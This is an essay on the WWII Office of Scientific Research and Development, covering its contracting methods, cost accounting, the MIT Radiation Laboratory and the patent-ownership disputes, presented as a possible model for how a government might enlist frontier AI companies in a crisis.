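# The OSRD's wartime research contracts as a model for mobilizing AI companies

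## What was the OSRD, and why is it compared with AI today?

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency that organized American research on new weapons and military medicine during the Second World War. It existed from June 1941 until the end of 1947, and Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, directed it. The OSRD contracted this research out to universities and companies, which kept their owners and managers and did the work with scientists on their own payrolls. The contracts contributed to microwave radar, the proximity fuze (a tiny radio device that detonates a shell near its target), mass-produced penicillin and the early work on the atomic bomb.

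The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems today are also private. People who expect a war or another crisis to draw the US government into AI have therefore looked to the 1940s for a guide to how it might deal with these companies.

### From the NDRC to the OSRD

When Germany attacked Poland in September 1939, the US government had no organization that could put civilian scientists to work on weapons in general. *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of the OSRD, reviews the existing organizations and finds none adequate (Baxter, 1968). The Army and Navy had laboratories, but these attracted few outstanding scientists in peacetime, and a war would overload them with routine testing. The National Academy of Sciences, created by Congress in 1863, advised government departments when asked. Its offshoot, the National Research Council, had almost no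 funds, and its committees were slow.

The position was better only in aviation. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), founded in 1915, had money from Congress, its own wind tunnels and research staff, and the heads of the Army and Navy air forces among its members. Bush joined it in 1938 and became its chairman a year later, soon after leaving the vice-presidency of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a privately endowed research organization. He came to want something like NACA for every other field of war research.

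Bush discussed the idea with Karl Compton, the president of MIT; James Conant, the president of Harvard; and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy. In May 1940 NACA's secretary drafted a bill for him. Then the German army swept across France, and Bush took the plan straight to the White House. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) dates his meeting with President Franklin Roosevelt to June 12. Roosevelt approved Bush's one-page proposal. He signed the letters of appointment on June 15, and on June 27 he approved the order that formally created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chair. Bush had already secured his colleagues' consent by telephone. According to Baxter, Conant wanted to know only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it.

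The committee had eight members: Bush, Compton, Conant, Jewett, the physicist Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the Commissioner of Patents, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. Bush took no division himself and gave one to each of the other civilians. Tolman led armor and ordnance; Conant led bombs, fuels, gases and chemistry; Jewett led communications and transportation; Compton led detection and instruments, which included radar; and the patent commissioner led patents and inventions.

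Bush had promised Roosevelt that the NDRC would supplement the military's research, not replace it, and he read his mandate narrowly, turning away work on steelmaking and synthetic rubber. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, welcomed the help because he expected procurement problems to overwhelm his laboratories. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor, so Bush had to find allies elsewhere in the Navy. Some people in Washington complained that a few scientists had gone around the established channels to get money and authority for new weapons, and Bush agreed in his memoirs that they had.

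The NDRC placed over 200 contracts in its first year, but its limits became apparent. It was responsible only for research, so someone else had to turn a promising device into one that factories could make and troops could use. It coordinated little with researchers at NACA and in the armed services. It had no role in medicine, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier war. Its money came from the president's discretionary funds.

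*Executive Order 8807*, which Roosevelt signed on June 28, 1941, created the OSRD to fill these gaps. The office was to be the "center for the mobilization of the scientific personnel and resources of the Nation", with a director who answered to the president and could contract with individuals, universities, scientific institutions and industrial firms. The order covered development as well as research. Congress now appropriated its funding.

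The NDRC continued as the new agency's weapons branch, with Conant as its new chairman, but it had less formal authority. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter 2016) notes that it could now only advise and assist the director. Alongside it, Roosevelt set up a Committee on Medical Research (CMR), which recommended contracts with universities and hospitals. Bush had been reluctant to take on medicine because he thought medical men feuded more than other people, and he agreed only when he was sure Roosevelt would back him in any fight with other agencies. The pharmacologist A. N. Richards of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the CMR, which spent about a tenth as much as the NDRC. An Advisory Council brought the heads of both branches and of NACA together with the Army and the Navy.

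By the end of 1942 the original five divisions were too few, so Conant's committee reorganized into eighteen divisions, two panels and two special sections, and later added another division. Section T developed the proximity fuze. Section S-1 handled uranium, which the NDRC had taken up in 1940 at Roosevelt's explicit request.

### Money, staff and contracts

At a breakfast in June 1940, Bush suggested that the NDRC might spend $5 million in its first year, and some of those present thought the figure very high. By July 8 he was asking the Bureau of the Budget for $10 million, and he got $6.5 million. Gross and Sampat give the yearly budgets as $6.2 million for 1940–41, $39.6 million for 1941–42 and $142.5 million for 1942–43. By the end of the 1945–46 fiscal year the OSRD had spent over $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars), nearly two thirds of it in the last three years.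 Time magazine put the prewar research budget of all American universities at about $30 million a year, and the OSRD's 1942–43 budget was almost five times that.

Scientists were scarcer than money. Irvin Stewart, the executive secretary who ran the OSRD's business side, estimated that its research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists by October 1941, before the United States entered the war. Few of them worked for the agency itself. At its peak, the OSRD had about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time and paid, while one contractor's laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, employed over 4,000 on radar.

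The economists Gross and Sampat give different counts of the OSRD's contracts in different papers. *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (2020), for which they collected the records of every OSRD contract from the archives, counts over 2,200 research contracts with industrial and academic contractors. *America, Jump-Started* (2023) also gives "more than 2,200" for 1940 to 1945. Their 2022 paper gives "over 2,500" by the end of the 1945–46 fiscal year, but the parts it lists add up to only about 2,170: 1,500 from the NDRC, 570 from the CMR and roughly 100 on atomic fission. The lower count is closer to that total and is safer to use.

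The contracts were very unequal in size. The two largest divisions were radar, which spent most of its money at MIT, and rocket ordnance, which spent most of its money at Caltech. Ten states received 90 percent of the spending.

### Three ways to mobilize research

A government that wants research done for a war can do it in its own laboratories, with scientists whom it hires or drafts. That had been the usual American practice. In the First World War scientists left their universities and firms to serve, which disrupted both, and Conant at first assumed that Bush meant to build government laboratories and staff them in the same way. Germany began the Second World War with a version of this approach. According to Baxter, it confined war research largely to the laboratories of the armed forces and the arms industry, left academic scientists to their peacetime subjects and drafted others by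 the thousand. (Baxter was writing the OSRD's own history, with a foreword by Bush, and had every reason to dwell on the faults of the alternatives.)

The government can instead contract for the research. It picks the problem and pays, and a university or company that has agreed to the terms does the work. This is contract mobilization, and the OSRD is the largest early American case of it.

A third option is for the government to take control of a laboratory or company that can already do the work, with or without becoming its legal owner. The federal government did this with the railroads during the First World War. Roosevelt's 1941 order gave the OSRD no such power, but it let the director sign agreements and transfer funds.

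In practice these methods overlap. Roosevelt told the OSRD to use government laboratories where they were available. Even the contracts disrupted university life more than the founders had intended. They had planned to leave each scientist in his own laboratory, and did so for much of the chemistry, optics and explosives work. But radar work needed airfields and rocket work needed firing ranges, and the NDRC ended up gathering people in large central laboratories. MIT held the contract for the Radiation Laboratory and managed it, but the laboratory was in most respects a new wartime institution. By 1945 its staff came from 69 academic institutions, and only one MIT professor sat on its steering committee.

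The committee decided to use contracts at its first meeting, on July 2, 1940. Gross and Sampat call this a radical move. Universities now depend partly on federal grants, but before the war the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. The National Institute of Health had existed since 1930, but it had a small budget and spent most of it in its own laboratories. Universities relied instead on industry and philanthropic foundations, chiefly Rockefeller and Carnegie, and many academics preferred it that way because they feared that public money would restrict their freedom. Earlier plans for large-scale government support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy, while spending public money required accountability. NACA had placed some contracts with universities for studies and reports, which gave Bush a small precedent.

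The prospect of war ended the deadlock. Contracts were quick because the laboratories and teams already existed. They appealed to scientists who wanted to stay where they were and to university presidents who wanted to keep their staffs together. Baxter explains that the committee at first relied more on universities than on companies because it foresaw that industry would soon receive unprecedented orders for weapons.

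### Why the comparison with AI

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable machines can run the model. The chips and data centers that a lab needs to train and run models are called compute.

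Most of this is in private hands, as was much of the scientific talent that Bush wanted in 1940. If a government came to regard advanced AI as decisive in a war, it could train models in its own laboratories, buy the work from AI companies under contract, or take the companies over. People look to the 1940s because the United States then had to make this choice for many technologies at once, quickly and in secret. The comparison has limits because an AI company differs in many ways from a university physics department or a wartime radio manufacturer. In his foreword to the 1968 edition of Baxter's book, Bush warned against assuming that an organization that had worked once would work again under new conditions, but he thought it just as wrong to disregard the past.

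People who make the comparison usually name the Manhattan Project, the Army program, created in 1942, that built the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat notice the same habit in writing on other crises, such as climate change and epidemics, and suggest that it may reflect limited awareness of what the OSRD did. The Manhattan Project grew out of Section S-1, one of dozens of OSRD programs, and the Army took over the work once the task had become building a weapon. Going by the Department of Energy's figures, the bomb received half a million dollars under the NDRC and $14.6 million under the OSRD, less than 3 percent of everything the OSRD spent. Under the Army it received $2.2 billion, about four times the OSRD's spending on all its programs.

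## How did an OSRD research contract work?

In the fall of 1940 the Navy wanted a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in an aviator's breathing equipment. The NDRC's chemistry division discussed the need at a meeting in Washington on October 3, which Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, attended. According to Baxter, Pauling spent several days considering which physical property set oxygen apart from other common gases. He settled on its response to magnets, designed a meter that used it, and developed the device under a contract between the NDRC and Caltech. The job was tiny by OSRD standards (one stage cost $4,250), but some of Pauling's correspondence survives and shows how the agency's contracts worked in practice.

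### From problem to proposal

Pauling's problem came from one of the armed services, while others came from the OSRD's own sections or from an Allied government. According to Gross and Sampat, a section turned the idea into a proposal with a plan of action, a list of possible contractors, and an estimate of the cost and duration. The committee voted on these proposals at its weekly meetings and forwarded them to Bush, who made the final decision. A section with an urgent request could go straight to Bush, who could authorize the work immediately. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programs had started at the bottom, in sections where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

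The sections had to know what each laboratory could do before they could name possible contractors. In the summer of 1940 Jewett wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their scientific staff and facilities. Conant then wrote to the fifty institutions best equipped for advanced research. He asked them to list only the fields in which they were exceptionally qualified, and to describe any current research that might be useful in war. By early August Carroll Wilson, Bush's closest aide, had compiled the answers into a report that the staff called "the Bible". The business office added new facilities as it learned of them. After Pearl Harbor the agency surveyed industrial laboratories in a similar way, partly because it hoped that a firm that had developed a device might go on to manufacture it.

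The NDRC put speed and quality ahead of cost. Stewart recalled that the need for speed "hung like a sword over the head of the Committee". The NDRC preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people, machines and buildings, and it did not try to spread the work evenly around the country. Its leaders expected criticism for concentrating the money in a few places but went ahead anyway.

The NDRC often chose a contractor because of one person who worked there. When the chemistry division needed certain arsenic compounds for chemical warfare, it went to the University of Nebraska because a faculty member there had done the most important recent American work on them. Sometimes the NDRC chose a researcher for general ability rather than knowledge of the subject. Conant and the chemist Roger Adams asked Werner Bachmann of the University of Michigan to work on explosives, which he knew nothing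 about, and Bachmann said his heart sank. Within a year he had developed a new process that, by Baxter's account, saved the government more than $100 million.

This method relied on the judgment of people who already knew one another. The committee members recruited the NDRC's first scientists largely from their own circles, and MIT, Harvard and Caltech, the home institutions of Compton, Conant and Tolman, all ran major laboratories for the agency. Compton, however, stayed out of the formal decision to put the radar laboratory at MIT.

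The medical branch had a more formal procedure. Laboratories sent their own proposals to the CMR, which passed them to the National Research Council. More than thirty of the council's committees, whose members included hundreds of leading medical researchers, reviewed the proposals in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers and gave each one a letter grade. The CMR usually followed the grades in its recommendations, and Bush gave the final approval. If nobody had proposed work on a problem the CMR considered important, its members approached suitable researchers themselves. Peer review of research proposals is routine today, but nobody in American medicine had done it on this scale before.

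### Starting before the contract was ready

Once Bush had approved a project, the OSRD sent the contractor a letter of intent, which authorized the work and promised that a contract would follow. Stewart recalled that contractors almost always started work under this letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions on August 29, 1940. The institutions were willing to begin at once, so research was under way on campuses across the country by the start of the September term.

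Much of what historians know about these procedures comes from the people who ran them. Gross and Sampat quote at length from Stewart's 1948 administrative history and warn that insiders' accounts may reflect their writers' policy agendas. Pauling's letters are a modest check on such accounts because he wrote them during the war, as a contractor.

On July 25, 1941, Bush authorized Pauling by letter to proceed with the oxygen meter, on the understanding that a formal contract for $4,250 would reach Caltech as soon as possible. The following February, Pauling (1942) told Stewart that no contract had arrived and that the work was already three-quarters complete. He asked Stewart to prepare a contract for a version of the meter that would fit the Navy's rebreather, a breathing apparatus that recycles exhaled air.

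The letter supports Stewart's claim that work ran ahead of paperwork, though the gap here was nearly seven months. It also qualifies Baxter's praise for the speed of the OSRD's contracting. Baxter credits Stewart with a streamlined system that moved ordinary contracts along quickly and handled difficult ones separately. He adds that the agency's small size helped, because Bush or Stewart could settle at once a question that might take a large department two weeks. In Pauling's case the decision came quickly enough, but the contract was slow. Although the delay did little harm to the research, Caltech worked for more than half a year with nothing firmer than a letter from Bush.

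Contractors took a similar risk over renewal. The OSRD typically wrote contracts for six months, with an informal understanding that it would extend them if the work was going well. Linus Pauling's renewal seems to have gone smoothly. In his *Letter from Linus Pauling to T.K. Sherwood* (1942), dated May 19, he thanked Sherwood for arranging the extension and accepted the new terms.

However, an informal promise depended on the agency having money. In July 1941 Congress was late passing the annual appropriations, so MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to half a million dollars in salaries for the Radiation Laboratory's key staff. When it looked as though this might not be enough, Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who personally guaranteed another half million. Congress soon provided the money. A poorer institution might have had more trouble covering the gap.

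### What the contractor agreed to do

The central term of the contract was the performance clause, in which the contractor agreed to carry out studies and experiments on a given problem and submit a final report by a specified date. The clause described the objective in general terms and, as Stewart put it, "no attempt was made to dictate the method of handling the problem". Bush called this "giving a man his head". He thought it was compatible with firm objectives, as long as the agency and the scientist had agreed on them.

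The OSRD paid for an honest attempt and a report of the findings, so a laboratory that showed an idea to be unworkable had still met its obligation. In an ordinary government purchase, the buyer specifies a product, and a supplier who fails to deliver it has broken the contract. Nobody could specify a microwave radar set in 1940, because nobody yet knew how to build one. A contract that promised a finished device would have discouraged careful scientists or pushed them toward easy problems.

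Gross and Sampat cite a historian's description of the document as "part contract and part grant". Like a grant, it paid for research and let the scientist decide how to do it. Baxter, though, insisted that the scientists were not receiving grants for pure research and that the government had hired them "to hit an assigned target". Both descriptions fit Pauling's letter to Stewart. He promised the government one instrument of the new type, which was more than the standard clause required. But he also asked that the $4,250 not be divided into salaries, wages and supplies, so that he could spend it as needed.

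The OSRD's contract clause eased the prewar conflict between scientists' autonomy and public accountability. Under it, a government agency could be responsible for choosing the problem and deciding whether to continue the work, while the laboratory was responsible for the science.

The Science History Institute's *Pauling Oxygen Meter* (1944) is a copy of the project's final report, one of more than 10,000 technical reports that OSRD research produced. In the summer of 1943, the laboratory had begun building six meters for trials, including one for airplanes, and it planned to send four of them wherever the NDRC wanted tests. But it could not supply the large numbers the government requested. According to the Wood Library-Museum's *Beckman D2 Oxygen Analyzer*, Pauling asked for help from Arnold Beckman, a fellow Caltech chemist who had helped found an instrument company, and Beckman agreed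 to manufacture the meters.

### Payment at cost

The OSRD paid its contractors on the principle of "no profit, no loss", meaning that a university or firm should recover the full cost of its war research and nothing more. Contractors submitted vouchers for direct costs such as salaries, equipment and supplies. The harder problem was overhead, the cost of things a project shares with the rest of an institution, such as laboratory space and administrative staff.

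Azoulay, Gross and Sampat's *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (2025) traces the modern American practice of paying for overhead to this wartime decision. In 1942 Bush set the overhead payment, on top of direct costs, at 50 percent of the salaries paid under the contract for universities and 100 percent for firms. Jewett, writing that year, called the policy "more or less arbitrary but seemingly equitable" and explained that firms got more because they paid taxes. For a project that spent $20,000 on salaries and $10,000 on equipment, a university would receive $40,000 in all and a firm $50,000.

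The rates may have been less uniform than this suggests. A Congressional Research Service history, summarized by the American Institute of Physics in AIP's *CRS Report* (1994), describes the wartime rate for universities as "up to" 50 percent of salaries and wages, not a flat 50 percent. The OSRD's audits may explain the difference. No accepted accounting standard separated direct from indirect costs, so a small staff examined the largest contractors one by one and told them which expenses to count as direct and which as indirect. In effect, each of these institutions had its own rate. Some universities seem to have tried to inflate their overhead and met resistance from the auditors. James Killian, who later became president of MIT, called the exact point of no profit and no loss a "metaphysical concept".

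In the final audits, auditors found that 51 percent of the large contractors had been overpaid and had to repay the difference. Stewart, who had run the system himself, nevertheless concluded that it had left institutions "neither richer nor poorer" for their war work. His conclusion holds better for the large contractors than for the small ones. Refunds corrected the errors that auditors found, but the agency could not audit everyone, so nobody knows how far the standard rates overpaid or underpaid the rest.

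Companies paid only at cost still had reasons to volunteer their best engineers, including patriotism, the patent terms, which firms fought over, and the prospect of later business. *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, a wartime article in the Harvard Crimson, put the number of contracts then in force at about 1,100 and explained the assumption behind them, which was that a firm should make its money from production rather than from the research that preceded it. A company that helped develop a radar component at cost was well placed to win orders for it afterward.

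Payment did not matter to some contractors. Several drug companies were already trying to synthesize penicillin when the CMR took up the problem. The CMR gave them token contracts that carried no money, mainly to arrange patent licenses and get information moving between the firms.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The same kind of contract also supported the OSRD's largest laboratory. In the fall of 1940, a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard came to the United States to exchange military secrets. It brought the cavity magnetron, which generated microwaves with far more power than any American equivalent. Microwave radar can use an antenna small enough for an airplane. The NDRC's microwave section decided it needed a central laboratory to exploit the invention.

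It chose MIT because a few scientists there had experience with microwaves, the institute could attract more, and the ocean and Boston's airport were close by for tests. The name "Radiation Laboratory" was a deliberate disguise, since it suggested nuclear physics. The NDRC approved an initial $455,000 in late October. Research began on November 10 with about 20 scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester. MIT and the government did not have a final contract until several months later.

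By January 1941 the staff were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes, and the laboratory agreed to build them. The contract called for studies and a final report, but its terms were loose enough to allow this. The laboratory continued to produce small batches quickly when the services needed them, and by 1943 much of its work had shifted from research to engineering, production and deployment.

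The laboratory's staff had grown to 3,897 by August 1945 (Gross and Sampat also give "over 4,000"). MIT's contracts for the laboratory came to $106.8 million, more than 200 times the first allotment and about a fifth of everything the OSRD spent. Short terms and a general objective let the OSRD expand the laboratory as results came in, whereas a rigid contract for a defined product would have needed constant renegotiation.

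When part of the work became distinct enough, the OSRD gave it a separate contract. Soon after Pearl Harbor, the laboratory set up a group to work on countermeasures, the jamming and deception of enemy radar. Because the group had different aims and security needs, the OSRD moved it to Harvard and placed it in a different division. It became the Radio Research Laboratory, led by Frederick Terman of Stanford, and had roughly 800 staff at its peak.

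Few companies knew how to make radar equipment, and those few were busy with other war orders. The Radiation Laboratory therefore could not simply build a working model and have a manufacturer copy it in quantity, as its founders had expected. Instead, it brought manufacturers into the development work. A company would send engineers to MIT to learn about the device and prepare drawings, and the partners built and tested prototypes before anyone set up a production line. Representatives of the company, the laboratory and the Army or Navy met frequently to settle designs, schedules, specifications and the choice of subcontractors. In the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often worked on a project from beginning to end, and the researchers followed it into the factory.

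The government did not have to manage a radio company or MIT for any of this, but the companies had to share engineers and technical details with a laboratory that also worked with their competitors. Bell Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope all supplied components and exchanged technical staff with the laboratory. By 1945 the armed services had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, most of it from industry.

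### Where direction came from

The performance clause gave contractors freedom over their methods, but the government kept control of what they worked on. The sections usually wrote the proposals, so a scientist with an NDRC contract was usually working on a problem the agency already wanted solved. For uncertain problems, the OSRD often paid several contractors to try rival approaches. When projects competed for scarce scientists and materials, it ranked them by importance, with radar, uranium and penicillin near the top.

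This control had limits, because the OSRD depended on the services to use what it developed. The services were more willing to ask for help with new technologies such as microwave radar than with the rifles, artillery and tanks they had long designed themselves. Baxter notes that the Army's Ordnance Department wanted little help from the NDRC with tanks.

Renewal was the second means. With six-month terms, the agency could regularly decide whether a project deserved more money, and it could let weak work lapse without proving that the contractor had broken the agreement. The CMR circulated progress reports, brought investigators together, and used the National Research Council's committees to decide which work to speed up and which to stop.

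A contract also brought benefits besides money. When Pauling asked for his overdue contract, he wanted it to keep the same project number so that the laboratory could use supplies it had bought with a priority certificate. Wartime shortages made such certificates valuable. The OSRD also helped contractors keep scientists who might otherwise have been drafted. A university that fell out with the agency could therefore lose this help as well as its research money.

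The Army, the Navy or both assigned at least one liaison officer to each NDRC project to provide day-to-day military guidance. These officers passed on information, arranged field tests, and helped move successful devices toward large-scale purchase. The laboratories needed their cooperation because an experiment might require an airplane, a blimp or a submarine.

In radar, the connection extended to military planning. From August 1942, Compton chaired a radar subcommittee under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Its members considered possible future operations, such as a landing in North Africa, and worked out what radar the forces would need. DuBridge reported the conclusions of its fortnightly meetings to the Radiation Laboratory's steering committee, and according to Baxter they had an immediate influence there. The laboratory could therefore change its priorities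 to suit the war without a new contract.

Liaison was less reliable elsewhere. A civilian working on aerial gunnery might not know that one Navy bureau was responsible for gun turrets and another for the sights. Even after he found the right officers, the services might send one to sea and another to Europe before his next visit. The OSRD reduced the disruption by maintaining contacts with the military at several levels, but turnover among liaison officers remained a problem throughout the war.

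## Who owned the inventions made under contract?

The NDRC and its contractors agreed fairly easily on what the contractors would study, but had more trouble agreeing on who would own the resulting inventions. The owner of a patent can stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a number of years, or charge them for permission. During the war the government was the main customer for radar sets and rockets, so companies cared about ownership chiefly because of what they could sell in peacetime.

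The engineers and scientists who made the inventions had little stake in the argument over ownership. Kreeger, a lawyer who had edited the Attorney General's 1947 report on government patent policy, wrote in *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* that organizations with government contracts almost always made the employees working on those contracts sign over their patent rights. Kreeger concluded that the real choice was between the contractor and the government.

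### The firms' refusal

The first NDRC contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether anyone should apply for a patent on an invention and who would hold title to it. Gross and Sampat trace this clause to the principle that the public should own the results of research it pays for. Several firms refused to sign, and long negotiations followed in 1940 and 1941.

Existing law did not settle who owned an invention made under a research contract with no patent clause. Kreeger thought a court would probably borrow the rules for employers and employees. The government would then own the invention if the contract had called for inventing, and would otherwise have only a free license to use it. In 1933 the Supreme Court had applied the employee rule to two researchers at the Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, who had made radio inventions there during working hours. Six of the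 nine justices let them keep their patents because their superiors had permitted the work but had not told them to do it. A court could have read an NDRC contract for "studies and experimental investigations" as calling for inventing or not, so both parties had reason to want the terms in writing.

Gross and Sampat quote Stewart's explanation of the refusal, from his *Organizing scientific research for war* (1948). The NDRC wanted leading companies to move their best people from their own projects to government problems, at cost. These companies had spent years, and often large sums of their own, building the know-how that made them attractive contractors. The government's problems often resembled their regular work, so an engineer on an NDRC contract might invent something the company would have reached later in its own program. Some contracts called only for a small change to something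 the company had already invented, so the government paid for a minor part of the result.

Under the first clause, the company could still lose the whole invention, because the government could refuse it a license to use the invention in its own business while licensing its competitors. For example, a radio manufacturer that had worked for ten years on a type of tube could adapt it for the NDRC without profit, and then only its rivals might be free to sell the improved version. Stewart wrote that the clause left contractors "completely subject to the judgment of the Government". He was defending a compromise he had helped administer, but the danger he described follows from the clause's terms, whatever other motives the firms had.

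The firms could also get better terms from the Army and Navy. Kreeger reports that the services usually paid research contractors their costs, overhead and a reasonable profit, and let them keep the commercial patent rights. In the fiscal years 1940 to 1945, the War Department required full title in only 37 of its roughly 11,500 research contracts. The Navy seems to have required it in none of about 2,350. These totals cover the whole war, so they are only a rough guide to what a firm could expect in 1940. Still, the NDRC was plainly asking for more patent rights than the services did and paying less.

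### The long form and the short form

The NDRC eventually drafted a second patent clause, called the "long form" because of its length. The original clause became known as the "short form", and the agency kept using it for some kinds of contract.

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to seek a patent | The government | The contractor, and then the government if the contractor declines |
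| Who holds title | Whoever the government chooses, usually the government itself | The contractor, if it files |
| What the other side receives | Whatever rights the government decides to give the contractor | An irrevocable, royalty-free license for the government |
| What the government may use the invention for | Any purpose, if it takes title | Military, naval and national defense purposes |

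A long-form contractor had to report all its inventions before the NDRC would settle the contract, so a company could not keep an invention out of the government's reach by not patenting it. If the company chose not to file for a patent, the government could file instead. The company then received a free, nonexclusive license, which let it keep using the invention but gave it no right to exclude others.

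The NDRC had wanted a license covering every government use, but the firms would not agree to one. The Army could therefore order equipment containing a long-form invention without paying a royalty, but a civilian agency that wanted the same equipment, for example to guide airliners, had no such right. The license covered other companies only when they were supplying the government for defense. To sell the invention to the public, they needed the owner's permission, which the owner could refuse.

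The license was also worth less to the armed forces than it might appear, because even without it, a patent owner could not have stopped them from getting the weapon. Chappell and Kenyon, in *Patent Costs of Military Procurement in Wartime*, trace this rule to 1918, when Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that court orders against suppliers could hold up war production. Congress responded by barring patent owners from suing companies that used their inventions in work for the government. Owners could sue only the government, in the Court of Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation".

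The free license therefore saved the government money and lawsuits that could last for years. Chappell and Kenyon, who had worked on patents for the Navy and the Army respectively, note that the Court of Claims did not decide its last case about military purchases in the First World War until December 1944. The court awarded about $2.9 million in the War Department's cases from that war. When the firms accepted the long form, they gave up similar claims on their new inventions and in return kept control of the civilian market.

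### Which contracts got which clause

The OSRD used the short form where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training for the work. According to Gross and Sampat, the short form became standard for the big university programs, including radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. Companies that brought their own know-how usually got the long form. Medical contracts used the short form because many people in medicine disapproved of patents, especially on publicly funded research, though the CMR made exceptions to attract some drug companies. Uranium contracts began with the long form, and the OSRD switched them to the short form once a bomb looked possible.

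The Radiation Laboratory shows why the government's claim caused little controversy at the universities. The laboratory's work relied on a British magnetron and scientists from dozens of other institutions, so MIT could hardly argue that it would have made the same inventions in the ordinary course of its own research.

Government title also suited the laboratory's work with competing manufacturers. If MIT had owned the laboratory's patents, it could have sold exclusive rights to one of these firms and shut out the rest. The government normally opened its patents to everyone or issued nonexclusive licenses. But a company with its own OSRD contract for a radar component would normally have had the long form, so the patents from the radar program were probably divided between the government and a number of firms.

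The OSRD applied a stricter rule to its own technical staff, who had to assign to the government any inventions they made in the course of their duties. The staff advised contractors on technical problems and moved among companies, universities and the armed forces. In a 1943 explanation that Kreeger quotes, Bush said that contractors trusted the staff partly because staff members were not trying to acquire rights for themselves. An engineer could show an unfinished idea to an OSRD visitor without worrying that the visitor would patent an improvement on it.

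According to Kreeger's figures, the OSRD took title in about one third of its contracts, but these accounted for more than $325 million, or about two thirds of its spending. They were therefore about four times as large, on average, as the others. MIT's contracts for the Radiation Laboratory would have made up about a third of that amount. Almost all industrial contractors kept their patents, but universities also kept theirs in about half of their contracts, so the agency did not decide title solely by whether the contractor was a university or a company.

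These proportions make the OSRD's policy easy to misdescribe. Contractors kept the patents under most of its contracts, but the contracts that gave the government the right to them accounted for most of its spending. People can therefore cite the OSRD as a precedent for private or public ownership, depending on whether they count contracts or dollars.

### How many inventions, and whose?

Gross and Sampat count nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents from OSRD contractors. Neither clause required anyone to seek a patent on every invention a contractor reported, and some inventions may not have been worth the cost of an application.

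In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat find that at the height of the war the federal government as a whole funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share. The effect of radar is clear in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes Cambridge and MIT. Electronics patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell almost back to its prewar level before a long postwar rise.

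The split of the 3,000 patents between the government and the contractors is harder to determine, because Kreeger's proportions refer to contracts and dollars. Companies that could keep their inventions had a commercial reason to file for patents. The Radiation Laboratory may also have produced fewer patents per dollar as it shifted from research toward production. The firms' share of the patents could therefore have been well above their one-third share of the spending.

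### Should the public have owned them?

Kreeger thought the government should have taken title in almost every case. He pointed out that when a private company paid an outside laboratory for research, it normally got the patents or an exclusive license. Under the long form, the government paid the full cost of the research but got only a limited license. The public might then have to pay a royalty for an invention that its taxes had financed, or go without it if the owner preferred to protect an older product.

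Companies without research contracts had a grievance too. At Senate hearings on atomic energy in 1946, Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado imagined two large competitors, only one of which had received government research work and the resulting patents. The other could complain that its taxes had strengthened its rival. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut added that this other company might have spent the war making tanks, which would bring it no advantage in peacetime. The firms that rejected the NDRC's first clause had said that serving the government should not make them lose their own field. By the same reasoning, a company that made tanks for the government should not have lost ground to a rival that did research.

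Kreeger reports that from 1940 to 1944 federal agencies paid almost 2,000 companies about $1 billion for research and development, and that the ten largest recipients got more than a third of it. Nearly all these contracts left the patents with the companies, and he feared that this would entrench the biggest firms. Gross and Sampat offer some evidence against that. They find that patenting became less concentrated after the war in the places and technologies that the OSRD had funded most heavily, as new firms entered. However, this is a local measure, and a national company could have become more dominant at the same time. Cambridge was also one of those places, and the government had the right to the patents from the radar laboratory there, so the finding may support the short form as much as the long one.

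Defenders of private ownership, including Bush, replied that a company might not spend heavily to develop an invention if competitors could copy it. Kreeger answered by citing the Alien Property Custodian, the office that managed property seized from the enemy. Between 1942 and 1945 it offered free, nonexclusive licenses on some 22,000 inventions, and nearly 1,000 licensees licensed about half of them. It also offered exclusive licenses for limited periods to anyone who could show a need for one. Only seven applicants made even a preliminary request, and none completed it. This is good evidence that many companies will use an existing invention without a monopoly on it. However, the NDRC's difficulty in 1940 was getting firms to put their best engineers on government problems, and this evidence does not show whether they would have done so without the prospect of a monopoly.

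Kreeger's evidence is weaker for his view that industry would have accepted government title if the agencies had insisted on it together. He cited the Army's Quartermaster Corps, which tried to get title for about six months before April 1945 and succeeded in about half its research contracts, even though firms could get better terms from most other military buyers. But the corps dropped the demand whenever a contractor raised "cogent objections", and the firms that had refused the NDRC's first clause presumably had such objections. Kreeger also assumed that the government would offer companies a reasonable profit, which the OSRD did not offer.

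Kreeger also argued that the government could obtain title without paying extra, because the OSRD used the same formula for costs and overhead whichever patent clause a contract contained. The formula does not really support this. The OSRD had fixed its rates for all contractors, so a firm that valued its patents could not ask for a higher price to give them up. It could only accept the terms or refuse, and several firms refused. Patent rights were part of what a company got in return for research on which it earned no profit.

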